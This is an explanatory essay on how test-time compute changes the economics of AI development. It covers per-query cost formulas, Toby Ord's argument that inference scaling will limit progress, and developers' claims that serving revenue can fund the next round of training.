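# Paying for AI progress through usage: test-time compute and the financing of scaling

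## Training costs, running costs and test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computing power a trained AI model uses on a single question or task. Until 2024 it played a small part in AI progress. Developers such as OpenAI improved their models mainly by training bigger ones on more data, and they paid for that training before anyone used the result. Since 2024, part of the improvement has come from having trained models do more computation on each question.

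The change matters for how AI development is financed. A training run is a large cost that the developer pays once, before any sales. Computing an answer to a customer's question costs little, but the cost recurs with every question, and the developer can pass it on in the price. One possible conclusion is that customers can now pay for AI progress as they go, so developers depend less on investors to fund ever larger training runs. Another is that a recurring cost is harder for developers to bear than a one-time cost.

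### Building a model and running it

The models are neural networks, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, the developer feeds examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. A training run is this process from start to finish. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers measure a model's work in tokens and usually charge by the token.

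Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. Post-training then refines the model. Its most important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt went. People sometimes judge the attempts, but a computer can check them in mathematics and programming.

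Training compute includes the computing for both stages. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of it and has grown quickly. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), cites reports that Elon Musk's company xAI used about as much computing on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its model Grok 4.

Inference means running a trained model, with its weights fixed, to produce output. The model generates one token at a time, and each token requires another round of computation, so an answer twice as long costs roughly twice as much to generate.

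### Three ways to spend more on one question

The most direct way to use more test-time compute is longer reasoning. Before it answers, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and the answer builds on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark, gets ground and then gets drowned. A model that answered at once gave "sugar cube", with a justification for each clue. A reasoning model used more computing to list a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compare them with the clues, and settle on the correct answer, the coffee bean.

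Developers now let customers adjust how much a model reasons. OpenAI's documentation for programmers describes a "reasoning effort" setting with levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model. A single request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Programmers do not see these tokens, but OpenAI bills them as output. A request that uses 9,000 reasoning tokens to produce a 500-token reply is billed as 9,500 output tokens.

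OpenAI made the case for longer reasoning in September 2024, when it announced o1, a large language model (LLM) trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, against the amount of reinforcement learning and, in a second chart, against the amount of computing o1 spent on each problem. Accuracy rose steadily in both charts.

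Both charts have logarithmic horizontal axes, so each equal step up in accuracy required multiplying the compute, and OpenAI left the numbers off those axes. Ord estimates from the slopes that a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's accuracy from around 20% to around 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from around 33% to around 66%. The research group Epoch AI reports these estimates in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) but finds it hard to draw strong conclusions from so few points on an unlabelled axis. The charts do show that more compute improved accuracy both in training and at test time.

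A developer can also have the model attempt the same problem many times and then pick one answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is each attempt's chance of success. A model that solves a problem one time in ten would have a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts, and a better than 99% chance in fifty. Real gains are smaller because attempts by the same model tend to share the same mistakes, and a correct answer is useful only if it can be identified. The method therefore suits tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing code that can be tested.

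The o1 announcement shows that o1 scored higher on the 2024 AIME when it made more attempts at each problem. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%, or 11.1 of the 15 on average. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised that to 12.5, and using a trained scoring model to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 13.9. The first gain of 1.4 problems took 64 times as many attempts. The second took about 16 times as many again, along with a better way of choosing among them.

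Selection mattered even more in a programming contest. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the human contestants' rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs and chose 50 using the public test cases, tests that the model had written itself and a learned score. It scored 213 points, while 50 candidates picked at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362 without any selection strategy, above the gold-medal threshold.

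The remaining way is to put a team of agents on the task. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, so it can plan, act, check the result and act again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such a team in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent splits a research question into parts and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. When asked to name the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 share index, the team found the answers, but a single agent that searched one company after another failed. The team outperformed the single agent by 90% on Anthropic's own research tests.

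Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of finding obscure facts online. Its agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams of agents about fifteen times as many. The company concluded that such teams are worth using only where the task is valuable enough to cover the bill. It also noted that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to the newer Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did, so better training can still help more than heavier use.

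Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. They reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By OpenAI's count, they used about 130 billion output tokens on that one problem.

### The cost of one query

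The cost of answering a query is the sum of two parts:

cost per query = F/Q + n·c

F is the development cost, meaning everything the developer spends to produce the model before selling it, including experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run. Q is the number of queries the model serves in its lifetime. F/Q spreads the one-off development cost over those queries, which is called amortisation. In the second term, n is the number of tokens per query and c is the cost of each token, so their product is the serving cost per query.

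Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and serves 100 billion queries, and an average query takes 1,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens. Development then adds 2 cents to each query and serving adds 1 cent, so each query costs 3 cents. The table shows how these costs change when the developer multiplies either the training bill or the tokens per query by ten, first with the same number of queries and then with ten times as many.

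| Case | F | Q | F/Q | n·c | Cost per query | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 billion | 100 billion | 2¢ | 1¢ | 3¢ | $3 billion |
| Ten times the development cost | $20 billion | 100 billion | 20¢ | 1¢ | 21¢ | $21 billion |
| The same, with ten times the queries | $20 billion | 1 trillion | 2¢ | 1¢ | 3¢ | $30 billion |
| Ten times the tokens | $2 billion | 100 billion | 2¢ | 10¢ | 12¢ | $12 billion |
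| The same, with ten times the queries | $2 billion | 1 trillion | 0.2¢ | 10¢ | 10.2¢ | $102 billion |

If the number of queries stays constant, using ten times the tokens is cheaper, at 12 cents per query against 21 for the expensively trained model. If queries grow tenfold, the expensively trained model's cost falls back to 3 cents per query, while the cost of the model that uses more tokens levels off at about 10 cents, however much usage grows. As Ord writes of test-time compute in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, unlike training costs, "these costs can't be made up in volume".

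Low volume favours test-time compute even more strongly than high volume favours training. If a model served only a million queries, its $2 billion development cost would come to $2,000 per query, and another 9 cents of tokens would be negligible. Zhao concludes that a developer expecting billions of queries does well to improve the model itself, while one whose value comes from a few difficult queries may do better to spend heavily on each of them.

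The Navier–Stokes run is at that end of the scale. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per million tokens. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, which is very little next to the cost of a large training run but far too much to spend on an ordinary question. This estimate is based on a public price, and OpenAI ran a different, internal model whose running costs it has not published. But the estimate is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives gave reporters, according to Axios.

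Test-time compute also lets the developer choose how much to spend on each query. Ord notes that the developer can spend a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question. Pre-training a bigger model raises the running cost of every query, including the easy ones. The table leaves out this increase because it holds c fixed while F rises tenfold, so it understates the cost of scaling up pre-training.

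Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran 2,993 medical requests through several models on the same pair of chips. For two models with 32 billion weights each, serving cost rose almost in proportion to the number of output tokens. The model that gave short answers produced about 345,000 output tokens for $0.36, while the other, a reasoning model, produced 3.44 million for $3.47. The reasoning model scored 69.6 on the medical test, against 65.5 for the other. A later, slightly smaller model from the same team scored 76.2 for $0.34, so generating more tokens was not the only way to improve the score, and it was an expensive one.

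As that last result suggests, the table leaves out how n and c change over time. Chips improve, software uses them better, and smaller models come to match older, larger ones. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, because each token of the newer model cost more. Developers can therefore expect n·c to shrink if they hold capability constant, but they may save nothing if they keep adding tokens to reach the next level of capability.

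### Inference inside training

Inference contributes to both F and n·c. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts practice tasks, and each attempt is inference because the chips generate tokens exactly as they would for a customer. The training algorithm then uses the attempt to adjust the weights, and no customer sees it. Ord distinguishes this inference-during-training from inference-at-deployment. The developer pays for practice attempts once, before the model goes on sale, so their cost belongs to F, not n·c.

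The same holds for synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. A developer can have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, then test them and add the best to the pre-training data for its next model. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of its predecessor, o1.

Suppose the developer in the example also generates 10 trillion tokens of practice and synthetic data at the same $10 per million. That adds $100 million to the $2 billion development cost, or a tenth of a cent for each of the 100 billion queries. Making each customer's query ten times longer would instead add $9 billion over the same number of queries. A figure for the share of a company's computing that goes to inference is therefore hard to interpret unless it separates the inference that customers use from the inference that goes into the next model.

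Using more compute for inference during training can reduce the inference needed later. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017. Its neural network could suggest moves unaided, but it played far better when a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind had the network play against itself with search, and trained it to predict the moves that the search had chosen. It then repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program rated 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The final network still rated 3,055 without search, because training had stored in its weights much of what had once required heavy computation on every move.

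Ord described this cycle in October 2025 as a plausible route for language models too, but cautioned that nobody had yet shown it working on them. A single turn of the cycle is already common in the form of distillation, where developers train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the output of a stronger one. They can also train a model to reason in fewer words, as Epoch AI says Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. In both cases the developer increases F to reduce n or c for every later query.

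### Buying, running and renting computers

The formula shows what a query costs over a model's life but not when the developer pays, which depends partly on how it gets its computers. Capital spending buys things that last for years, such as chips and the buildings that house them. The buyer pays up front, and its accounts spread the price over the years of use as depreciation. Operating spending covers ongoing expenses such as electricity, repairs and salaries. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company pays by the hour, so the chips are an operating expense for the developer, and the cloud company does the capital spending.

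Zhuang and colleagues compared the cost of owning an Nvidia A800 chip with the cost of renting comparable computing power. If the chip costs 120,000 yuan (about $17,000) and lasts three years, depreciation comes to about 64 cents an hour, electricity to 8 cents and maintenance to 6. They put the total at about 79 cents. Renting from large cloud providers cost between $2.82 and $5.64 an hour.

The gap overstates the saving, because the 79 cents leaves out the server around the chip, the networking and the staff. It is also the hourly cost only if the chip runs around the clock. If the chip runs 70% of the time, each hour of use costs about $1.13. The owner also has to pay $17,000 per chip upfront, which, as the team points out, can rule out ownership for a buyer that needs hundreds of chips, even at a low hourly cost.

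Most of the serving cost is fixed. About nine-tenths of the 79 cents is depreciation and maintenance, which the calculation includes whether or not the chip is answering questions. Someone has to buy the chip before any queries arrive, and loses money if they never do. A developer that rents chips can shift that risk to the cloud company, unless the cloud company requires a compute commitment. This is a contract to take capacity in future years, which the developer often has to pay for even if it doesn't use it.

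So the split between F and n·c differs from the split between early and late spending. A developer can pay for a training run by the hour on rented chips, and it can serve customers on chips it bought years before. In the table, the developer with the larger training bill needs $20 billion before it can sell anything. The developer that uses ten times the tokens needs only $2 billion for the model, but at the higher volume its customers use $100 billion worth of serving, on machines that must already be installed. Customers pay as they use the model, so who funds the model and the machines before that, and how soon can customers' payments take over?

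## The view that per-query costs will limit scaling

Customers' payments can take over the financing of scaling only if they grow as fast as the cost of the answers, and Toby Ord doubts they will. Ord set out the argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and revised it that October for the research institute GovAI. Developers can keep improving their models by spending more on each query, but then they have to charge more for it. Ord expects most customers to soon reach the limit of what they will pay, and specialist customers to reach it somewhat later.

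### Why higher volume does not help

Selling a model for longer, to more people or more often to each person spreads the training cost over more queries but adds to the serving cost. In the comments on *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), an essay about reinforcement learning (RL), Ord concludes that a developer that uses 100 times as much compute per query needs customers who will pay about 100 times as much per query, unless the cost per token falls.

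A query covers its cost when the customer is willing to pay at least F/Q + n·c. If the developer uses k times as many tokens per query while better chips and software divide the cost of each token by g, the serving cost becomes n·c × k/g. Once serving makes up most of the total cost, willingness to pay has to rise by a factor of about k/g. With 100 times the tokens, customers must pay about 100 times as much if token costs don't change, and about 10 times as much if token costs fall tenfold. The price can stay about the same only if token costs fall a hundredfold.

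The rule becomes more accurate as token use grows. For the model that cost $2 billion to develop and serves 100 billion queries, using 100 times the tokens raises the cost per query from 3 cents to $1.02. That is only a 34-fold increase, because development made up two of the original 3 cents. Another tenfold increase in tokens raises the cost to $10.02, almost ten times as much.

In a Forethought essay, Ord estimates when a model's serving compute overtakes its training compute. Training compute is roughly the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and serving compute is the number of weights times the number of tokens generated for users. A model of GPT-4's class trains on about 10 trillion tokens. If its answers average 1,000 tokens, serving compute overtakes pre-training compute after 10 billion answers, and Ord believes commercial frontier models usually reach that number.

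Beyond that point, scaling test-time compute is much more expensive than scaling pre-training. Developers usually split a tenfold increase in pre-training between about three times the weights and three times the text. Only the extra weights make the model more expensive to serve, so the total bill rises about threefold. A tenfold increase in tokens per answer raises the bill almost tenfold and improves the model less. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times the test-time compute improves a model about as much as five times the pre-training compute, so matching a tenfold increase in pre-training takes about 27 times the tokens. Dividing 27 by 3 gives roughly the figure Ord used in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, where he said that each tenfold step in pre-training that a developer replaces with test-time compute makes every use of the model about ten times as expensive.

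### What Ord expects to follow

Software companies spend heavily to write a program but very little to supply it to each additional customer. This gives the company with the most customers an advantage, so companies set low prices to win them and the market ends up with a handful of firms. Ord thinks AI developers have worked similarly. If the next hundredfold increase in compute goes into answering queries, each additional customer will cost more to serve and size will be less of an advantage, which might leave more room for smaller firms.

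The example model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a rival spends the same $2 billion on development but serves a tenth as many queries. Its cost per query is 21 cents, seven times the larger firm's 3 cents. If both use 100 times the tokens, the rival's cost rises to $1.20 and the larger firm's to $1.02, a difference of only 18%. But the rival still has to raise $2 billion before its first sale, and it may pay more for its chips than a bigger buyer does. Ord claims only that money becomes "less of an overwhelming advantage".

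Smaller firms can also avoid the development cost by using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Ord expects such models to lose some of their appeal, since their users must still pay the full cost of running them.

After a training run, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of the new model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that they could run millions of copies. If each copy needs 100 times the compute to reach the same ability, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Ord adds that the developer could instead run as many copies as before at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei put the models' speed at 10 to 100 times that of a person, so the slowed copies would work at 10% to 100% of human speed. Either way, the developer has much less to sell at launch from the chips it already has.

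Test-time compute also lets richer customers buy better answers. Ord compares earlier chatbots to Coke, which Andy Warhol said was the same for the president and a bum on the corner. Everyone got the same quality for about a dollar a day until OpenAI introduced a subscription, at ten times the price, for the version that used the most compute.

The last consequence is that the first AI systems that can do a person's job may take longer to change the economy. If they cost much less than the person, developers can sell their work at a large profit and spend it on chips to run more copies, which earn more profit. Ord supposes that reaching this ability through pre-training would take 10,000 times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and that developers reach it through test-time compute instead. A system that would have cost $1 an hour to run might then cost $10,000 an hour. Few employers would use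 it, and this cycle would not start until costs fell. Ord sees an advantage in the delay, because researchers could study the systems, and governments could see them at work, before they changed the economy.

The argument holds only if most new capability comes from test-time compute, prices fall too slowly to offset the extra tokens, and the value of an answer does not rise with its cost.

### Where new capability comes from

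Ord turns to test-time compute after ruling out the alternatives. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, but Ord points out that the company announced GPT-4.5's retirement about a month after launching it. Ord suspects that developers are running out of high-quality text to train on.

Ord argues that scaling reinforcement learning has been cheap only because it started from almost nothing. For example, if reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pre-training for OpenAI's o1, then it added 10% for o3, which used ten times as much. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, which may already have happened with xAI's Grok 4, the next tenfold increase raises the total training cost from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pre-training compute, would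 now take a million times the reinforcement learning compute or a thousand times the test-time compute. In a separate analysis of the first reasoning models, Ord attributes most of their gains to longer reasoning.

Epoch AI thinks the returns to reinforcement learning may be better than this. It cites a study in which one training method improved more than twice as fast as another when given more compute, and it expects that developers have improved their methods since o3. A commenter on Ord's essay also objected that training lets a model solve tasks that an earlier model could not have solved with any amount of test-time compute. Ord accepted this, but replied that the new ability is mostly longer reasoning, which customers pay for at every use. Epoch AI agrees with Ord on that point, since harder tasks often need more steps.

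Ord has also softened the conclusion. In October 2025 Ord wrote that scaling would no longer pay for itself and would basically stop. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, February 2026), Ord expected developers to keep scaling pre-training, reinforcement learning and test-time compute together, perhaps in the ratio 3:1:2, and predicted that the boost from added compute would be about half as strong as before. Ord expected a noticeable slowdown in 2027 or later, so the rapid progress of 2026 is only weak evidence against the prediction.

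### How fast prices fall

Ord assumes that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of a given amount of test-time compute about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls faster, five- to tenfold a year, partly because its estimate also counts savings from models that need fewer tokens. It gives the example of the first AI system able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI adds that the trend may slow because very small models may never be good general agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

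Ord had heard a version of this objection in early 2025, when people answered criticism of o3's running costs by saying that the price would soon fall. In April, Ord checked the figures for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and found that its organisers had raised their estimate for the cheaper version of o3 from $20 per puzzle to $200. Because this was a corrected estimate, it shows how uncertain the early figures were but not whether prices were rising or falling. Ord does not expect any given ability to stay expensive, and said in the interview that the speed at which costs fall would determine when society feels the effect of a new system. On that account, high per-query costs delay the spread of each new ability but do not prevent it.

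Lower prices do less for tasks that are well beyond a model's ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The simplest assumption is that the chance of success halves each time the task grows by one horizon. A model would then complete a task ten times as long as its horizon about once in a thousand attempts. Ord argues that falling prices can't make up for such low odds and that only longer horizons can. Later analysis by Gus Hamilton, which Ord finds persuasive, gives models better odds on long tasks than this assumption does.

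### Spending heavily on only a few queries

A developer can increase compute for only some queries, rather than using 100 times as much on all of them. Suppose it gives the hardest 1% of the example model's queries 1,000 times the tokens. Those queries then cost about $10 each while the rest still cost 3 cents, so the average rises from 3 cents to 13. The developer has to find customers who will pay $10 for a hard answer, which is much easier than persuading everyone to pay 1,000 times as much for everything.

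Ord doesn't dispute this, and the first essay says the tasks that gain most are those that have answers a computer can check, need methodical reasoning, or take people a long time. The objection therefore holds, but only for some of what people use AI for. Ord argued in the February discussion that reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree test-time compute, improves mainly the skills that developers can check automatically and care enough to train. If so, progress on benchmarks, which tend to test those skills, overstates progress elsewhere. A developer could charge programmers and mathematicians for heavy computation while everyday answers improved much more slowly.

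### Whether harder tasks are worth more

The commenter who questioned Ord about reinforcement learning also thought that willingness to pay would rise fairly easily. The commenter's reasoning was that models with longer time horizons can do longer and more complex work, and customers will pay much more for it. The commenter expected AI to stay cheaper than hiring a person for the same task, even as its running costs rose.

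Ord based his answer on household budgets. Many people pay about $1 a day for AI. If the next big improvement takes 1,000 times the test-time compute, they would have to pay $1,000 a day at current token costs. Ord thinks most people would pay at most $10 a day, or $3,650 a year, which is far more than they spend on their computer and phone. They might pay $30 a day, about what it costs to own a car, but only if they also used AI much more. So consumers could pay for one tenfold increase, and the remaining hundredfold would have to come from cheaper compute. That would take about four years at Ord's rate of threefold a year, or two to three years at Epoch AI's rate.

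This reply is strong for people asking a chatbot everyday questions, but Ord concedes that it is weaker for businesses. Ord accepts that customers in fields such as coding might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much for the same number of queries to a somewhat better system, but doubts that many would.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judges whether rising costs are a problem by comparing the cost of a model's work with the cost of paying a person to do it. Suppose a model does a two-hour job for $10 that a person would do for $200, and a later model does an eight-hour job for $40 that a person would do for $800. The cost has quadrupled, but AI still costs 5% as much as the person, so customers have the same reason to buy it. If the later model needed $400 for the eight-hour job, it would cost 50% as much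 as the person, and one more such step would make it more expensive than the person. Greenblatt counts only this second pattern as inference scaling, the kind that runs into a limit, and suspects that most of the progress in 2025 followed the first. One likely exception is the mathematical olympiad results, for which developers greatly increased compute relative to human cost.

Ord replied that Greenblatt was "on to something" and agreed that one kind of rising cost is harmless and another is not, but wasn't sure Greenblatt had distinguished them correctly. Some of METR's data supported Greenblatt's view, because for short tasks, time horizons grew much faster than spending. But Ord had found signs that the newest agents were getting more expensive per hour of human work they replaced. Greenblatt pointed out that METR's cost curves come from stopping agents partway through a task, so they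 probably understate what a model could do if a developer set it up to work on a small budget, and Ord agreed.

The least settled part of the argument is how much more a harder task is worth. In the February discussion, Ben West, a participant, noted that if a person's hourly wage stays constant, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, which can't offset a cost that more than doubles. West thought this too simple and asked for evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities. Ord offered none. West had mentioned two OpenAI charts in which the company's compute and revenue both roughly triple each year. Ord doubted that the extra compute had caused the extra revenue and thought it more likely that growing revenue had let OpenAI buy more compute.

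## The view that revenue pays for the next round of compute

Both of those charts come from a blog post by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Ord and Friar agree that growing revenue lets OpenAI buy more compute. Friar also believes that more compute brings in more revenue. If both claims are right, each round of spending on compute might earn the money for the next.

### Compute and revenue at OpenAI

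In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) calls the loop a "flywheel". OpenAI buys compute and its researchers use it to build stronger models. Stronger models make better products, more people use them, and the revenue pays for more compute.

The post gives three years of figures. Compute is measured by the electrical power the computers can draw, in gigawatts. Revenue is the run rate, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The last column is the ratio of the two.

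| Year | Compute | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that OpenAI would have grown faster with more of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. The Decoder was less sure, noting that OpenAI was raising money at the time and had investors to convince.

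Three pairs of compute and revenue figures that rise together can't show which drives the other. If customers want more answers than OpenAI's computers can produce, extra compute leads to extra sales. If sales growth comes first, as Ord suspects, the extra compute is only a result of it. Or investors may have paid for the compute because they expected growth, while demand for chatbots rose for other reasons.

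Data-centre lead times count against the simplest version of the loop, in which this year's revenue buys this year's compute. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve data-centre capacity. OpenAI must therefore have arranged much of its 2025 compute when its revenue was between $2 billion and $6 billion a year, which means someone was betting on future revenue.

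Revenue doesn't have to grow in step with compute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier (up 1,368%), while its compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high (up 300%), according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A shortage of compute can limit sales, but revenue per unit of compute also depends on the model and on who is buying.

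For the financing of scaling, revenue per gigawatt matters more than the matching growth rates of revenue and compute. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the yearly cost of compute at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, OpenAI's revenue from 2023 to 2025 would barely have covered its computers, let alone its staff, though the comparison is rough because costs may have been different in earlier years. A company whose revenue barely covers its compute could triple both every year and never have anything left over to pay for the next tripling.

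The ratio of revenue to compute seems to have improved since. OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its run-rate revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Dylan Patel expected OpenAI to have more than 5 gigawatts of compute by then. Those forecasts imply a little under $14 billion of run-rate revenue per gigawatt.

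### Profitable models in a company that loses money

Amodei argues that an AI developer can be a sound business despite annual losses. "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," he said in an interview that The Decoder reported. Philipp Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* sets out the example Amodei gave Stripe co-founder John Collison. A developer spends $100 million on a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. The developer also spends $1 billion in 2024 on a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and then spends $10 billion in 2025 on a third. Each model that has gone on sale has earned twice what it cost, but the company has lost $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

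The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let C be the development cost of the last model, and suppose the model returns r times that amount after serving costs. While it is on sale, the company develops a successor that costs g times as much. The company's cash flow for that period is

rC − gC = (r − g)C

The last model's own profit is (r − 1)C, whatever the successor costs. So a model is profitable if r is above 1, but the company covers its spending only if r is at least as large as g. Here is the result for a model that cost $1 billion and returns twice its cost:

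| Growth in cost (g) | Return on the last model | Cost of the successor | Company's cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| 1 | $2 billion | $1 billion | +$1 billion |

The model earns a $1 billion profit in all three rows. In effect, r is the fastest growth in spending that a company can fund from its own sales. A company with r = 2 can double its spending with each model. To triple its spending every year, as OpenAI has roughly done with its compute, it would need r = 3 and a new model every year.

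Amodei used slightly different numbers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve and brings in $4 billion, while its successor costs $10 billion to train. So r is 3, but the company still loses $7 billion.

The losses stop when g falls. Suppose the developer in the first example follows its $10 billion model with another that costs the same. The first of these returns $20 billion, of which $10 billion pays for the successor and the rest more than repays the $8.9 billion of earlier losses. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on that first $10 billion model. If it returned only half its cost, it would lose $5 billion, while the two smaller models before it made only $1.1 billion between them. Amodei accepts this risk. Dubach quotes him saying that if models stop improving, there may be a one-time loss on money already spent,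 after which the business returns to its earlier size.

Amodei gives two reasons for expecting g to fall. Compute has been growing about threefold a year, and he thinks even an economy transformed by AI might grow by only 10% to 20% a year, so at some point the money runs out. Before that, the returns on extra training compute diminish. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising the training share to 70% would cost another $20 billion and give it only 1.4 times as much training compute. Amodei thinks the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

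Ord treats diminishing returns as a reason to expect slower progress, and Amodei treats them as the reason AI companies will eventually make money. Both can be right, because a company that stops increasing its spending can fund itself from revenue but also stops scaling. Amodei's argument is a good reason to expect AI companies to survive, but it is weaker support for the idea that customers can pay for tenfold jumps in training cost, because at g = 10 each model would have to return ten times what it cost.

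Dwarkesh Patel objected that a company can't skip the next model. If it did, he said, it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins because it would no longer have the best model. On this view, developing the next model is part of the cost of staying in business, and the profit on any single model means little. Amodei replied that AI will probably settle into an industry of three or four large firms, like cloud computing, where the cost of entry keeps competitors out and margins stay above zero. He added that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do.

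Dubach questions the value of r in the example, which assumes that every model returns twice its cost. Customers would have to value each improvement enough to sustain that return as costs rise tenfold. Open-weight models make this harder. If a free alternative matches a $10 billion model after six months, the developer may not have time to earn its $20 billion.

The value of r also depends on which costs go into C. Dylan Patel estimates that a leading developer has been using about 50% of its compute for research, 10% to develop the models it releases and 40% to serve customers. In Amodei's example, it is unclear whether the $1 billion includes research. If it covers only final development, and the research cost five times as much, as in Patel's split, then C is $6 billion, r falls from 3 to 0.5, and the model lost money.

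### From serving profit to training

Dylan Patel said in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. At the lower cost, a developer that spends $10 on serving takes in $50 and can put the whole profit into training. By his account, these margins are recent. OpenAI lost money on every sale when it first served GPT-4 on older Nvidia chips, and both companies relied on investors' money until the start of 2026.

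If a megawatt of compute costs $10 million and earns $50 million when used for serving, the revenue covers its own cost and that of four megawatts of training. If a megawatt costs $15 million, the same revenue covers a little over two megawatts of training. Patel describes a 60–40 split between training and serving, which needs only one and a half megawatts of training for each megawatt of serving. To pay for both, serving has to earn two and a half times what its compute costs, or $25 million to $37.5 million per megawatt. Patel puts typical revenue at $30 million to $40 million per megawatt, so on his figures serving revenue would roughly cover all of a developer's compute.

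Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. It spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If 40% of that compute served customers, as Patel estimates, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $4.50, but if the true share was 60%, the figure falls to about $3. The investor Tom Tunguz similarly attributes the gap between high margins on serving and thin operating profits to spending on training runs and staff.

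Patel expects developers to give customers a shrinking share of their compute. If each megawatt used for serving earned five times what a megawatt of compute costs, serving could take up just 20% of the computers and still pay for all of them. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that developers need a large serving business only because it pays for more training compute. He thinks the shift has already begun, because Anthropic adds more compute every month while its monthly gains in revenue have levelled off. That pattern would also appear if demand were cooling or prices were falling, so it isn't strong evidence by itself.

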